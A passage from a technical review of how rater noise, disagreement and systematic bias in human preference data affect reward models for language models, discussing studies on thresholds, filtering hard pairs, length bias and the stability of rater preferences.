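Fang and colleagues obtained the threshold labels from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, so the estimated standard deviations may not describe human raters. They trained reward models on four sets of comparisons and tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on MultiPref, a collection of human comparisons, adding the thresholds raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% for the standard Bradley–Terry model to between 78.4% and 82.1%. On PPE-P, the standard model was more accurate, at 59.3%. With HelpSteer3, adding the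 thresholds improved accuracy on both benchmarks.

A model with means and standard deviations but no thresholds performed about as well as the standard one, as expected if comparisons can't separate the means from the standard deviations. The models without thresholds also lacked the extra labels, so some of the improvement seen with thresholds may come from copying a stronger model's judgement. Training a standard reward model on the same labels would show how much modelling the variance contributes.

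A standard deviation for each response can help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. When Fang and colleagues selected the best of several responses, they got better results by lowering the scores of responses with uncertain rewards. A noise scale for each prompt can't be used this way, because it is the same for every response to the prompt.

Fixed boundaries between answer categories can play a similar role. In a model by Zhang and colleagues, a rater reports a tie if the perceived difference is below 0.5, a slight preference up to 1.5 and a significant one beyond that. If these boundaries are the same everywhere, the mix of these answers can be used to estimate how much perceptions vary. Khorasani and colleagues point out that if the boundaries can widen or narrow from prompt to prompt, any change in the noise scale could instead be explained by a change in the boundaries.

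### When raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues examined MultiPref, in which four annotators compared each pair, and HelpSteer2, which had three to five annotators per pair. They looked for pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, leaving out those with only ties or slight preferences. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the apparent causes. A pair could have several:

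| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

At most a quarter of the divided pairs involved disagreement about errors, which is the kind of disagreement closest to a difference that is hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, but their evidence is indirect because they inferred the causes from the text. The same person might choose the shorter response one week and the longer one the next.

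The standard reward models in the study often favoured one response strongly even when annotators were divided. For example, a model trained on average HelpSteer2 scores predicted an average gap between the two responses of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Using the size of the gap to identify divided pairs worked slightly worse than guessing. A model that predicted a mean and variance for each response did better, with a detection score of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores are still too low to identify individual divided pairs reliably.

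Expertise doesn't eliminate disagreement. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the two crowdworkers and two screened experts who judged each MultiPref pair. The two experts gave different answers for 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a possible answer. Among the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

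Ordinary noise could explain many of these reversals, so they don't necessarily mean that experts and crowdworkers have different standards. If all four annotators independently picked the better response 82% of the time and never called a tie, about 9% of such pairs would also have opposite winners, though ties make this comparison rough.

The evidence also conflicts on whether close comparisons produce more disagreement. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports lower agreement among annotators when the systems they compared were similar in quality. In Jha's data, the majority answers of experts and crowdworkers differed on 48% of pairs from the most closely matched models and 51% of pairs from the most widely separated ones. But a better model doesn't give a better response every time, so the gap between two models is a poor guide to how close a particular pair of responses is.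 Jha's figures also measure disagreement between groups, which can follow a different pattern from disagreement within them.

Agreement between annotators is at best an indirect measure of accuracy. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used pairs of outputs constructed to differ in quality, so the researchers knew which one was supposed to be better. Annotators preferred that output 66.9% of the time and agreed with the majority of other annotators in 66.2% of cases. If every pair had the same gap, 66.9% would correspond to a scaled gap of only 0.70. That could reflect small differences in quality, noisy annotators, or annotators who were judging by different criteria.

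Long prompts can lead to worse responses as well as harder judgements. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected 26,804 comparisons of medical answers from more than 736 clinicians, who also scored each answer for accuracy and harmlessness. Answers to the longer case descriptions failed on accuracy 39% of the time, compared with 24% for the shorter ones. Clinicians therefore had to choose between flawed answers more often in the long cases, though this doesn't show that they judged those cases less reliably.

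Reading behaviour may help to identify the source of disagreement. In the mouse-tracking study described in the discussion of long sessions, de Langis and colleagues found that annotators disagreed more when their reading paths were long and looped back and forth, and agreed more when they re-read text. A long path could mean that the difference between two responses is hard to find, but it could also mean that the responses are nearly tied.

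### Dropping or down-weighting hard pairs

Developers often remove hard pairs instead of modelling their noise. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence for this practice. They trained models on half of the comparisons and measured their prediction error on the other half. Training only on the pairs with the lowest error raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9% to 16% compared with ordinary DPO.

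A model with 3 billion parameters did best with the easiest 64% of pairs, and one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed a small model's capacity. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, so they inferred that wrong labels were not the main problem. But reversing labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 60% are right, reversing them all leaves 60% wrong, so the test can't rule out ordinary label noise.

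Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* against discarding hard pairs, which they define as pairs whose two responses have similar quality scores. Including these pairs in DPO made the results worse, perhaps because training on nearly identical responses can lower the probability of both. But the model improved when they trained it to imitate only the preferred response from each hard pair. A near-tie contains little information about which response is better, but both responses may still be good.

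Both studies mainly use UltraFeedback, a data set whose quality scores come from language models rather than people. Their results therefore apply to pairs that are hard for a model to learn or close in score, and human raters may not find the same pairs hard.

Filtering by agreement doesn't correct the distortion from unequal noise. Suppose three raters judge each pair in the earlier example, and developers keep only the judgments on which all three agree. They would keep 69% of the judgments for the clear prompt and 41% for the hard one. Requiring three independent raters to agree cubes the odds that the label is right, which triples the learned gaps from 2 and 1 to 6 and 3. The reward model's predictions become more confident, but the hard prompt's gap is still half the clear prompt's. If developers then tripled the penalty λ, they would get the same tuned model as without filtering, but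 with less training data.

Giving the hard prompt less weight doesn't change its best-fitting gap either, because the loss for that prompt is lowest at a gap of 1 whatever its weight. Weighting can help indirectly, since a reward model uses the same parameters for all prompts. The less the hard prompts count, the more their scores depend on what the model has learned from easy ones. This is useful if good answers to both kinds of prompt have the same qualities, but risky if only the hard prompts test advanced mathematics.

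In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learned the weights from their effect on a small set of trusted comparisons. They applied it to 155,577 human preferences from Chatbot Arena users. The weights reduced prediction loss on new science, mathematics and coding comparisons by 15%, to 0.578. The best method that dropped examples reached 0.619. Some of the gain probably came from favouring relevant topics rather than less noisy answers. The method also needs trusted labels, which may be hardest to obtain for hard prompts.

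More accurate predictions on weak preferences don't guarantee better responses. Chittepu and colleagues found that their method predicted new comparisons best when it represented all preferences equally, but produced better responses when it used strong preferences more often. They suggest that gaining accuracy on weak preferences can reduce accuracy on strong ones.

### When the error is a bias

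As the noise scale q grows, the probability that a rater chooses the better response falls towards 50% but never below it. No positive value of q can therefore explain a case where more than half of the raters would choose the worse response.

Suppose a short response is better than a long one by 1 unit. On one prompt, q is 2.5, and a rater chooses the short response 60% of the time. On another, q is 1, but raters give the long response a bonus of 1.4 for looking thorough. The perceived gap is then −0.4, and a rater chooses the short response 40% of the time. If a majority of independent raters sets the label, it will be correct this often:

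| Raters per pair | Noisy prompt | Biased prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 84% | 16% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

More labels correct the error on the noisy prompt and make the reward model more certain of the wrong answer on the biased one.

Difficulty can cause such a bias even if raters like length equally on every prompt. Suppose the better response leads by 2, but the worse one is longer and gets a bonus of 1. On an easy prompt, raters see the whole lead, and 73% choose the better response. If they notice only a quarter of the lead on a hard prompt, the perceived gap is −0.5, and only 38% choose it. A noise scale can't describe this change, because it would shrink the lead and the bonus by the same factor.

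The clinical comparisons are compatible with this kind of bias, but they don't show that clinicians usually choose the worse answer. Elhassan and colleagues found that the clinician's preferred answer had a lower accuracy score than the rejected one in only 2.1% of comparisons, and a lower harmlessness score in 4.0%. The preferred answer scored no higher on harmlessness in 46% of comparisons, but most of these were ties, where choosing the clearer answer is not a mistake.

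Elhassan and colleagues also compared how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices. On a measure of fit where 0 means no better than guessing, style (length, clarity and completeness) reached 0.59, accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.55, and all the features together reached 0.73. Style therefore adds about 0.18 to the fit from accuracy and harmlessness alone, and they add about 0.14 to the fit from style alone. Much of the predictive power overlaps, perhaps because a complete answer can also be a medically better one.

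*JudgmentBench* has a similar problem. Length was associated with about 66% of the annotators' advantage over chance in choosing the better output, but the better outputs also tended to be longer. To measure a bias towards length, researchers would need pairs of equal quality and different length, or pairs in which the shorter response is better. Comparing the results for easy and hard prompts would then show whether the bias grows with difficulty.

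Systematic errors can be more harmful than random ones of similar size. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) altered some of the ratings used to train a model that combines several automated judges. With random changes to 30% of the ratings, the model still explained more than half of the variation in preferences. It explained less than 40% when half the ratings were consistently too high or too low, or avoided the ends of the scale. Because the shares of altered ratings differ, these results don't show exactly how much more harmful the systematic errors were.

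A reward model can also develop a bias that its raters don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives an example in which reward models chose a vague, broad answer while most people preferred one with specific technical details. Developers should therefore check what the raters chose before blaming them for a reward model's bias.

Separate ratings for accuracy and style can reveal some biases. Elhassan and colleagues reversed a preference whenever the same clinician had given the rejected answer a higher score for accuracy or harmlessness. This changed the ranking of the language models, but it can't correct an error the clinician didn't notice. Raters need more expertise to catch those errors, or a way to check the answer, such as running the code.

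### Do the answers reflect preferences at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether raters always have a preference to report, as all these methods assume. Survey research has long found that people answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether answers reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them, especially for judgements about values.

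In PRISM, a data set in which people rated responses from 1 to 100, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another data set, an annotator rated a request for help with sabotaging a reactor as completely harmful and a reworded version as harmless. Removing the least consistent annotators from that second data set changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

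Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the reply that a richer noise model could handle such answers. If a rater chooses response A in 75% of contexts, this can reasonably be treated as a weak preference and used for training. If a rater has no preference, the gap is zero and the answers split evenly. They accept this argument for opinions that vary with context, but object that a noise model can't separate answers based on such opinions from answers with no opinion behind them. They add that wording or presentation order can push answers in one direction, a bias that more data won't average out.

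The objection is strongest for such directional effects, where it matches the limit on the noise scale. The greeting example is less convincing as evidence about comparisons, because someone who doesn't know whether "Hi there! How can I help you today?" deserves 10 or 100 may still always prefer it to an insult. The changed verdicts don't prove a directional bias either, because random ratings on a 100-point scale can pull a high average down (see the previous section).

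Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between responses of clearly different quality probably reflect stable preferences. They leave open whether removing inconsistent answers would improve a reward model. To find out, developers could repeat hard comparisons with the responses swapped and the prompt reworded. They could then train one reward model on all the answers and another on the stable ones, and test both on responses whose quality experts have verified.
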